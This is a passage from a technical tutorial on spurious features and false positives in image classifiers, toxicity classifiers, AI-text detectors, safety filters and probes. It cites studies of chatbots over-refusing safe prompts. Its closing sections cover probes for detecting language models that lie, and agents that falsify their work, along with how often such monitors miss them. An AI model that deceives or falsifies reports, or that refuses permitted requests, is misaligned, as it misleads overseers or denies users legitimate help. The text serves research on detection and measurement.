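Three common ways to balance groups are subsetting, upsampling and upweighting. Subsetting discards images until every group is as small as the smallest. In Waterbirds the smallest group has 56 images, so subsetting keeps 224 of the 4,795 images. Upsampling shows images from small groups to the network more often, and upweighting multiplies their effect on the loss. To match the largest group in Waterbirds, each of the 56 images would have to count about 62 times, and so would any wrong label among them. Hill and colleagues found that upsampling and upweighting by group made worst-group accuracy fall sharply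 during training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and on CivilComments. Subsetting by group did not have this effect.

All three methods require someone to label the spurious feature in every training image. Just Train Twice avoids this by training one network, then training a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) compared these approaches on several datasets, along with last-layer retraining and group DRO, which uses group labels to concentrate training on the group with the highest loss. The table gives accuracy on the minority groups, where the usual association does not hold.

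| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Subsetting | Upweighting | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 68.5% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 40.2% | 59.2% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 63.2% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 91.1% | 94.7% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 76.0% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 82.2% | 87.1% |

Group labels clearly helped, but no method was best on every dataset. Last-layer retraining did about as well as the methods that used group labels for the whole training set, although it needs only a small balanced set.

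### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining keeps the network's features and changes only how much each one counts. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze every layer except the last.
2. Collect a small set of held-out images in which every combination of category and spurious feature is equally common.
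3. Run these images through the frozen layers and fit new last-layer weights to the resulting features.

The last step is ordinary logistic regression, which takes minutes even for a large ImageNet network. It can succeed only if the frozen features contain enough information about the object. To find out whether they do, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds that differed in the share of backgrounds matching the bird. They then measured the networks' worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of birds against plain grey.

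| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that had seen no exceptions in training did very badly on ordinary images, but it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues inferred that standard training had taught the first network the core features, but that its last layer gave the background too much weight.

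The network in the last row of the table saw no backgrounds in its Waterbirds training, so it could not have learned from that training to link them with a kind of bird. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was still about as low as that of the network trained with 95% matching backgrounds. Unfamiliar backgrounds can therefore cause errors without a learned association.

Kirichenko and colleagues also used the joined images of Shah and colleagues, on which networks had relied entirely on the digit in the upper half. When the lower half showed another digit or an item of clothing, a network with a new last layer could identify it with high accuracy, even if the two halves had always agreed in training. When the lower half showed a car or truck, the hardest case, this worked well only if the halves had disagreed in at least 1% of the training images. The networks had therefore learned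 more about the lower half than their original answers showed.

### What retraining does to false positives

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the procedure on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Le and colleagues therefore pasted patches into some malignant images to create the missing group.

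| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Land bird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Water bird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Water bird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy for water birds on land rose by almost 20 percentage points, to about the level that Kirichenko and colleagues reached by training a whole network on balanced data.

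The benefit is less clear for someone who wants fewer false "water bird" reports. The false-positive rate fell from 13.5% to 8.7% for land birds on water, but it rose from 0.4% to 4.4% for land birds on land. If 95% of land birds are on land, as in the training data, the repair more than quadruples the overall rate, from 1.1% to 4.7%, even though it achieved its aim of raising worst-group accuracy. False reports of cancer also rose among benign lesions without a patch, from 5.7% to 22.3%.

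Part of the increase may come from a change in base rates. The skin network trained on 1,914 malignant and 14,445 benign lesions, but the balanced set has equal numbers of each. By the earlier base-rate correction, this difference alone would raise every "malignant" logit by about 2, moving a lesion's probability from 0.20 to 0.65 without any change in how the network treats patches. To separate the two effects, an investigator can adjust the repaired classifier's threshold until its recall matches the original's, then compare their false-positive rates.

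The skin results are also weak evidence that retraining removed an association with patches. If patches had strongly pushed the original network toward a benign prediction, it should have missed a larger share of malignant lesions with patches than without. It missed almost the same share of both, so its misses probably had more to do with the rarity of malignant lesions in training.

After retraining, the classifier was more accurate on lesions with a patch than on those without, in both categories. The new last layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches, which appear only beside malignant lesions, from real ones, which appear only beside benign lesions. If so, the repair introduced a new spurious feature.

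### Why retraining works

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer on held-out images could help even when those images were as unbalanced as the training images. Hill and colleagues first suspected that neural collapse explained this. In neural collapse, the features of all the training images in a category cluster around their average. Most water birds in the training set are on water, so the average would mostly reflect those images, and the last layer would fit the exceptions badly. The features of held-out images do not cluster in this way, so a last layer retrained on them might move towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the best worst-group accuracy under certain conditions.

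The experiments supported neither part of this explanation. Hill and colleagues measured collapse as the ratio of feature spread within categories to feature spread between them, which should approach 0. It did not on any of four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. The retrained last layer also had not reached the maximum-margin direction after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin in the held-out set correlated only weakly with its test accuracy, at about 0.28 on Waterbirds and between −0.14 and 0.06 on CivilComments.

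They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, in both the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. Worst-group accuracy after retraining closely followed that of a whole network trained at the held-out set's ratio, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The pattern was less consistent on CelebA, where one of the five correlations was only 0.35.

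Better balance also accounts for the earlier successes without group labels. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues had retrained on part of the more balanced validation set. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

e^(−γp)

where p is the original network's probability for the correct category and γ is a constant. With γ = 4, an image with a p of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with a p of 0.9. Most exceptions have a low p, so the weighting balances the groups without anyone having to label them. It also boosts images with wrong labels, since the network gives a low probability to those labels too.

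These results partly support the view that the fault lies in the last layer. If a new last layer does about as well as a whole network trained on balanced data, unbalanced training can't have damaged the features much. But Hill and colleagues note that there is still no substantial theory of why networks learn core features alongside spurious ones. Equal group sizes aren't always best. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

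### Features that mix the object with its surroundings

Retraining works less well if the core and spurious features have merged before the last layer. Le and colleagues found that retraining set 65% of the last-layer weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin images. Some of the neurons that kept a large weight responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion only when there was no patch and otherwise responded to the patch.

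A mixed neuron may be harmless, because the last layer can combine several of them so that their responses to the patch cancel. Le and colleagues also identified these neurons from heat maps, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate. A better test is to measure how much the spurious feature still affects the output.

Chew and Wang measured this on images that joined a digit to a small photograph. The photograph determined the label, and in training the digit usually agreed with it. They replaced each part in turn with one from another image, measured how much the output changed, and calculated

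core share = change from replacing the photograph / (change from replacing the photograph + change from replacing the digit)

The core share was 69.9% for the standard network, 81.6% after last-layer retraining, and 95.6% for a network trained on images in which the digit was unrelated to the label. Retraining therefore removed less than half of the digit's excess influence.

They trace the remainder mainly to global average pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that averages each filter's responses over the whole image. Suppose a filter responds equally to birds and water, and its output covers four positions in the image. A bird in the first position gives (2, 0, 0, 0), and water in the last gives (0, 0, 0, 2). Both average to 0.5, which discards the difference in location, so the last layer can't use this filter to tell them apart.

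Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a weighted one. A small added module computes the weight of each location from the responses of all the filters there. They trained this module and the last layer on the balanced set, and the core share rose to 95.2%. Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the last layer adjusted more weights but reached only 85.7%, so the number of trainable weights alone does not explain the gain.

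The joined images suit this method because their two parts never overlap. On coloured digits, where the spurious colour covers the same pixels as the digit's shape, the method did no better than ordinary last-layer retraining. On the six main datasets, it improved minority-group accuracy by 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points over last-layer retraining.

Pretraining may also affect how much retraining the last layer helps. In Chew and Wang's main experiments, which started from random weights, retraining raised accuracy on Waterbirds by only 6 points. Le and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and gained almost 20 points. The two studies used different networks and measures, but some of the core features that retraining recovers may come from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues did find well-learned core features in networks without pretraining, though on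 simpler images.

Last-layer retraining needs counter-examples, so it won't work if even the held-out set has none. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, instead made composites of cut-out objects on random backgrounds. They used CLIP and SigLIP 2, two vision-language models whose features for a composite are close to the sum of those for the object and the background. The cosine similarity between the composite's features and this sum averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for similar networks trained on ImageNet labels.

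Averaging an object's features over many backgrounds cancels most of what is specific to each background. Zaazou and Thomas trained each model to produce this average whatever the background, then fitted a last layer to Waterbirds images in which every bird appeared on the background typical of its type. Worst-group accuracy exceeded 90%. Object and background appear to be largely separable in these models, and a last layer goes wrong because it lacks examples that show which part to ignore.

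In a control experiment, they replaced the averages with two arbitrary targets, one for each kind of bird. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on composite images but fell to 11.7% on real photographs. Testing only on composites would have made this repair look successful.

### Removing a component from the logit

Developers who have already identified a spurious component can subtract it without retraining anything. Neuhaus and colleagues call their version SpuFix. It uses the neural PCA components described earlier, where α_l is the amount that component l adds to a category's logit:

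repaired logit = logit − sum over the spurious components of max(α_l, 0)

The formula subtracts only positive contributions, because cancelling a negative α_l would raise the logit. A negative α_l means the picture shows less of the feature than the category's average training image does.

In the earlier two-neuron example, a feeder component added 1.4 to the hummingbird logit of photographs with a feeder and subtracted 1.4 from those without one. SpuFix removes the added 1.4 but leaves photographs without a feeder unchanged, so the feeder's effect falls from 2.8 to 1.4. Half of the effect remains because half of the training photographs in that example include a feeder, so the component's average contribution is midway between its values for the two kinds of photograph.

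When a feature is either fully present or absent, SpuFix removes a share of its effect equal to the share of the category's training images that lack it. If 15% of hummingbird photographs showed a feeder, SpuFix would remove 85% of the feeder's effect. It would remove little of the effect of an ice rink that appears in nearly every picture of a puck.

On a robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost correct answers had relied on a spurious feature, as with photographs labelled "puck" in which no puck is visible.

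SpuFix also works on other classifiers. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in the new classifier's weighted features that rises and falls most closely with α_l over the category's training images. This takes no new labels. The gains were smaller, with AUC rising from 0.803 to 0.819 for a ConvNeXt-L and from 0.910 to 0.913 for a version pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

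The AUC measures only ranking, so these figures don't show how many false positives disappeared or what the classifier reports instead. Suppose a classifier always reports the category with the highest logit, and its two highest logits for an image of an empty feeder are 4 for "hummingbird" and 3 for "bee". Subtracting 1.4 from the "hummingbird" logit lowers it to 2.6, so the classifier reports "bee", which is also a false positive.

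### When false positives move to another category

The easiest repair is to raise the threshold. It requires only labelled examples to choose the new value, but it fails if the false positives score as high as real cases. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, tested a detector that draws boxes around signs of six grape diseases. Wang ran it on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato plants, so any grape disease it reported was a false positive. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 still left 1,408 photographs with a report of mosaic virus, and 744 of those had a mosaic virus report that scored above 0.7.

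Mosaic virus accounted for 4.9% of the boxes in the training data but most of the detector's false boxes. Its training boxes usually enclosed a whole leaf and had a median size of 43% of the image, compared with medians of 0.6% to 8% for the other diseases. Wang retrained the detector on altered versions of the data and counted the false boxes again. Some counts in the table are approximate because they come from rates per image.

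| Training data | False mosaic virus boxes | False botrytis boxes | All false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,379 | 3,537 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic virus removed | 0 | 5,350 | 7,056 |
| Mosaic virus boxes shrunk | 1,805 | about 3,660 | 5,971 |
| Botrytis boxes shrunk | about 2,990 | about 560 | 3,956 |

Removing the mosaic virus class eliminated 5,379 false boxes, but the total fell by only 2,120 because false boxes for other diseases increased. False reports of botrytis, a grey mould, rose by 51%, and those of downy mildew rose from 215 to 1,225. Counting only false reports of mosaic virus would have made the repair look perfect. The repair also left the detector unable to find real cases of mosaic virus.

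Shrinking each mosaic virus box to the central quarter of its area worked better and kept the category. But the detector's average precision for mosaic virus, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds, fell from 0.76 to 0.46. Part of the fall may be because smaller boxes are harder to match, but the detector may also be finding fewer real cases.

Wang then did the opposite and enlarged the boxes for black rot, which had the smallest, until they were about as large as those for mosaic virus. The new detector produced no false black rot boxes, and mosaic virus still accounted for half of the false boxes. Large boxes can therefore increase the number of false positives without determining which disease the detector reports, and Wang did not find out what does determine it.

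This is a single preprint about one detector and one training set. Wang trained each altered version only once and estimated the variation between runs from average precision, which is a poor guide to variation in the number of false boxes. Removing mosaic virus also removed 10.5% of the training images. The training set contained almost no healthy plants, so errors might move between categories less readily in a detector trained to recognize healthy leaves. The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, but checking for the same problem takes little effort.

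### A checklist for judging a repair

1. Measure recall and the false-positive rate for each group before the repair, and include pictures that show the spurious feature without the object.
2. Test on pictures that nobody used to find the feature, make the repair or choose its settings.
3. Set the threshold of the repaired classifier so that its recall matches the original's, then compare false positives.
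4. Count false positives in every category, and look at what the classifier now reports for the pictures that led to the investigation.
5. Recalculate the overall false-positive rate and precision for the mix of inputs expected in use. An improvement in a rare group may cost more errors in a common one.
6. If the repair relied on edited or composite pictures, test it on real ones.
7. Add the feature to pictures and remove it again, and measure the logit each time. If its effect is as large as before, fewer errors may only mean that the classifier has become more reluctant to report the category.
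8. Make a sham repair of the same size, such as removing a random component or altering an unrelated category. The real repair should do clearly better.
9. Repeat any retraining from several random starts, and compare the improvement with the variation in false positives between runs.
10. Look through the correct reports that the repair lost. Some may have been right only because of the spurious feature, but the others are a real cost.

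## Checking text classifiers, safety filters and probes

A text classifier can form the same kind of false association as an image classifier, but with a word, writing style or topic instead of a bird feeder. Words are easier to investigate than textures in one respect, because a program can count how often each appears in the training data.

### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores online comments for abuse so that moderators can hide or review them. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

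The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training set, we can estimate how many of the comments containing a term were toxic:

toxic share for a term = frequency in toxic comments × 9.6% / frequency in all comments

| Term | Frequency in toxic comments | Frequency in all comments | Estimated toxic share |
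|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |

Suppose a classifier's only input were whether a comment contained "gay". Training would bring its predicted probability of toxicity to about 58% for comments with the word and 9% for the rest, a difference of about 2.6 in the logit. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag every comment containing the word, which would make the word a harmful spurious feature. A real classifier also uses the other words, but Dixon and colleagues argue that theirs was trained on too few harmless uses of the term to learn when it matters.

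Training data can cause false positives even when its labels are correct. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes a toxicity classifier whose developers had checked the labels before training. Users still found false positives on comments with identity terms. A second audit found that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were correctly labelled toxic.

Dixon and colleagues measured the problem with 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything". Half of the sentences were toxic. They summarised the differences between terms as

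false-positive equality difference = sum over terms of |overall false-positive rate − false-positive rate for the term|

If the overall false positive rate is 10% and three terms have rates of 5%, 5% and 20%, their absolute differences from the overall rate add up to 20 percentage points. The sum would be the same if the third term had a rate of 0%, so an investigator also needs the separate rates.

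Calculating a separate AUC for each term can completely miss that a classifier scores comments about one group too high. In a simulated example, the classifier had an AUC of 0.93 on each of three sets of comments, about tall, average and short people. But it raised the score of every comment about short people, so many harmless ones scored above toxic comments about the other groups. The AUC for all the comments together was only 0.79.

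To repair the classifier, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. If 58 of 100 comments with a term are toxic, adding about 500 harmless ones brings the toxic share down to 9.6%. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be shorter. The AUC on the template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, so the improvement depended on which passages they added. The repaired classifier's AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

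Template sentences are simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced a large test set of real comments in which crowdworkers had marked references to identities. The researchers used it to find further biases in public classifiers.

This fault persists in later classifiers. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech, but missed hateful comments in coded language. Relying on explicit words can cause both errors, because the reclaimed slurs and opposing replies contain such words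 and the coded comments do not.

### Toxicity classifiers in unfamiliar communities

Recent tests on particular communities show how often the flags are wrong. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested classifiers on Weibo and Reddit posts about otome games, a genre of romance games.

| Classifier | Weibo precision | Weibo recall | Reddit precision | Reddit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective API | 37% | 58% | 25% | 39% |
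| OpenAI Moderation API | 41% | 12% | 17% | 6% |
| Detector built on DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 80% | 74% | 57% |

Three out of four Reddit posts that Perspective flagged were harmless. Given its accuracy of 93%, this implies a false-positive rate of only about 5%. Its precision was low because toxic posts were rare. OpenAI's result is harder to interpret because its flag also covers subjects such as self-harm, which the human labelers may not have counted as toxic. A fourth classifier, COLD, was 95% accurate on Reddit even though it correctly identified no toxic posts.

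*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) sorted a classifier's false positives by content. In a sample of posts from online communities about AI, the classifier flagged 32 of the 654 that people had judged harmless, or 4.9%. Thirteen criticised AI companies or products in strong language, nine disagreed with the other side without insulting anyone, seven were jokes, quotations or remarks about the writer, and three reported harassment by others. The last three errors are especially serious because a moderator who relied on the classifier might hide a complaint about abuse.

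Among the sampled posts from polarised communities, the classifier made 25 false positives and missed 22 toxic posts. These errors nearly cancel in an estimate of how common toxicity is, so the estimate can be close to correct even though many individual flags are wrong.

### UNMASK: finding the pattern and testing whether the classifier uses it

A word can be associated with a label in the data without the classifier relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for such associations and added a test of the classifier itself. Their procedure has four steps:

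1. **Propose patterns.** A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as "contains a religious keyword". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Another model checks the code, and the program merges near-duplicates.
2. **Test the data.** The program runs the code on labelled texts and looks for patterns that occur unusually often with one label. To guard against coincidence, the association has to appear again in a second set of texts.
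3. **Screen the classifier.** Among texts that should not get the label, the program compares how often the classifier reports it with and without the pattern. For toxicity, this means comparing the false-positive rates of harmless comments with and without, say, a religious keyword.
4. **Edit the pattern out.** A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and a separate model checks the meaning. If the edits significantly lower the label's probability, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

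The second step measures the association between a pattern and a label by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label in texts with the pattern divided by the odds in texts without it. If 60 of 100 texts with the pattern have the label, and 20 of 100 texts without it do, the odds ratio is (60/40) / (20/80) = 6.

Ravuru and Srivastava first applied the procedure to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to tell these cases apart. BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. One pattern both used was a word such as "never" or "not" in the second sentence, which made both models more likely to predict a contradiction. BERT also used three other contradiction patterns that RoBERTa did not, although the training data were the same, so a list of associations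 in the data would not have revealed this difference.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the final test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association in the data need not affect the classifier. But removing the pattern lowered the probability of a contradiction by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The pattern appeared in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish the effect.

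On CivilComments, a collection of comments labelled for toxicity, the language model proposed 1,695 patterns, and the program selected ten of them. The test indicated that both classifiers used all ten. The table shows the average change in BERT's toxicity probability after the edits.

| Pattern | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Derogatory words such as "idiot" | −66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 |
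| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 |
| Interjections | −24.3 |

These figures overstate the effect of each pattern, because edits to comments with more than one pattern removed several at once. When the edits removed only one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT. Derogatory words are a doubtful example of a spurious feature, since an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic and may be hard to remove without changing the correct label. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

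As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the procedure on film reviews, where words such as "terrible" are legitimate evidence of a negative opinion. None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. This supports the test, because replacing "terrible" with an equally negative phrase should hardly change the output of a classifier that recognizes both as negative.

The patterns can also replace hand-made group labels in last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, retraining this way raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported with hand-labelled groups. Another repair trained the classifier alongside a small model that received only the patterns as input, to make the classifier less likely to learn them. On comments about each of the eight identities tested, this repair produced fewer false positives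 but missed more toxic comments than the same repair with a simple word list.

UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses associations with topic and style. An investigator could look for those in the classifier's activations. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) do this in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, where they rank a news classifier's autoencoder features by the errors that accompany them.

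### Writing style in detectors of AI text

Detectors of AI-written text can wrongly flag a person's writing because of its style. Many early detectors used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are under a language model. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does text by people who use a small vocabulary and simple sentences.

Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven detectors of AI-generated text wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The same detectors made few errors on essays by American eighth graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the TOEFL essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%, which suggests limited vocabulary contributed to the errors.

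The sample in this comparison was small, and the two groups of writers differed in age and assigned tasks as well as in native language. In 2024, researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which runs TOEFL, trained their own detectors on a large sample of essays from the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants. They found near-perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. This shows that detectors need not be biased in this way, but the ones that Liang and colleagues tested may still be.

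Commercial detectors have improved since then. Jabarian and Imas reported in 2025 that the best of three commercial detectors had a false-positive rate close to zero on most kinds of text. A school that wants to use such a detector still needs to know the false-positive rate for its own non-native writers. Even a detector with a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

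### Harmless requests that share words with harmful ones

A chatbot's language model may refuse a dangerous request itself, or a separate classifier, called a safety filter, may block the request or the answer. Both can produce false positives when a harmless request resembles a harmful one. For example, someone who asks "how to kill a Python process" wants to stop a computer program, but "kill" also appears in requests for help with violence.

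Röttger and colleagues built a test set called XSTest in 2023 to measure how often models refuse safe prompts. It has 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and questions about historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Meta's Llama 2, an early and especially cautious model, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright.

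Developers usually report much lower rates, because they measure refusals on ordinary traffic. In early 2025, Anthropic tested filters around its Claude model. The filters reduced the share of harmful test prompts that got through from 86% to 4.4%, and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, the company reported that a newer system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

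These averages can hide a high rate on one topic, just as the overall false-positive rate hid a high rate on images with spurious features. For example, if one request in 200 concerned toxicology and all the wrong refusals fell on these requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the filter wrongly refused 10% of questions about toxicology. Tests such as XSTest show how a filter handles difficult requests, but not how often users make them.

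### Probes for harmful requests

A linear probe, a small classifier trained on the language model's activations, can serve as a filter and adds little computation. Anthropic's 2026 system uses probes alongside other classifiers.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes of this kind detect harmfulness or only the wording of harmful requests. They trained probes on the last layer of several language models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate, so doing well on this test did not require understanding harm.

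They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the form of each sentence, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the same requests, the false-positive rate fell to between 0% and 17%, so the form of the sentence had caused most of the errors. On XSTest's safe prompts, where individual words are the main difficulty, the false-positive rate was 40% to 80%.

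This failure is unsurprising because one training collection consisted of harmful instructions and another of ordinary questions or tasks, which made sentence form a reliable guide to the label. Relying on sentence form also made the probes miss harmful requests phrased differently. Probes trained on either of two collections of harmful prompts detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

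The experiments therefore show that a probe trained on such data should not be used as a filter, but they do not show that every probe has the same fault. Adding harmless requests with the same sentence form as harmful ones would push the probe to put less weight on form, just as adding harmless uses of identity terms pushed toxicity classifiers to put less weight on those terms.

### Accurate probes that detect the wrong concept

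Researchers also use probes to find the direction of a concept inside a network, as in the earlier procedure for removing a feature. They often treat a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the direction is right. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested this assumption on a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings.

For each object, researchers trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then ran the probe on more images without the object and collected 50 false positives. They used these as the "positive" examples for a second probe, so its training data contained no images of the object. For a second "horse" probe, the positive examples would all be pictures without horses that the first probe had misclassified, such as pictures of fields.

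The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, where guessing would give 50%. Their directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. The ordinary probes had apparently learned much of the same background as the misaligned ones. For instance, a visualisation of the "car" direction contained vegetation and pieces of road.

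False positives can also contain objects that resemble the target, such as a van in a test for cars, so not everything the two probes share is background. In a second experiment, replacing the background with a random one lowered the ordinary probes' accuracy from 83% to 55%. Random backgrounds may confuse the network for other reasons too, but the accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%.

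If a "car" probe's direction includes roads, removing it to explain a false positive could lower a logit that depends on roads, and the investigator would wrongly blame cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest removing the misaligned probe's direction from the ordinary probe's direction, with the same calculation that removes a feature's direction from the activations. In their "car" example, this made the road and vegetation much less visible. They note that training with more of the difficult negative images might work better.

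### False alarms in probes for deception

Some researchers hope to detect when a language model is lying by using probes that look for a difference between the activations behind true and false answers. These probes can go wrong in the same way, because other things often vary along with truth in their training data.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight probes from earlier studies. One of the tests separated truth from obedience. They gave a model a question such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer broke the instruction, as "(13)", while the false one followed it, as "[11]".On Llama 3.3 70B, almost all the earlier probes had an AUC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the honest but disobedient answer as the less truthful one. The one exception scored 0.96, but it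 tended to give reversed results on other tests. In many of the probes' training sets, an instruction told the model to be honest or to lie, which made it easy to confuse truth with features of the instruction or of the model's response to it.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe with added examples in which the model had been told to answer wrongly. It scored 1 on this test and 0.976 when true and false answers appeared under the same role-playing instruction, such as to act as a conspiracy theorist. Training the probe for this kind of test partly explains the perfect score. The role-play result is better evidence because the training data did not include the role-play answers. The new probe probably still has other confusions, since one of the earlier probes, on another model, scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar tests but only 0.17 on the role-play answers.

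More varied training may help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) traced probe failures in the Gemma 3 models to training texts that covered too few styles. Probes trained on more styles reached an average AUC of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note that earlier probes raised false alarms on honest responses, and they doubt that a single probe can detect every kind of deception. Their best universal probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so the second figure is an upper estimate.

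A probe with a high AUC can still miss many positives when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on records of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. The probe had an AUC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral steps, it detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% reduced detection to 18.9%.

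The false-alarm rate applies to each step, and an agent may take dozens of steps in a run. If false alarms were independent, a probe with a 2% rate would flag 64% of honest 50-step runs at least once. At a 1% rate, it would still flag 39% of them, and it would miss four out of five of the runs it was meant to catch.
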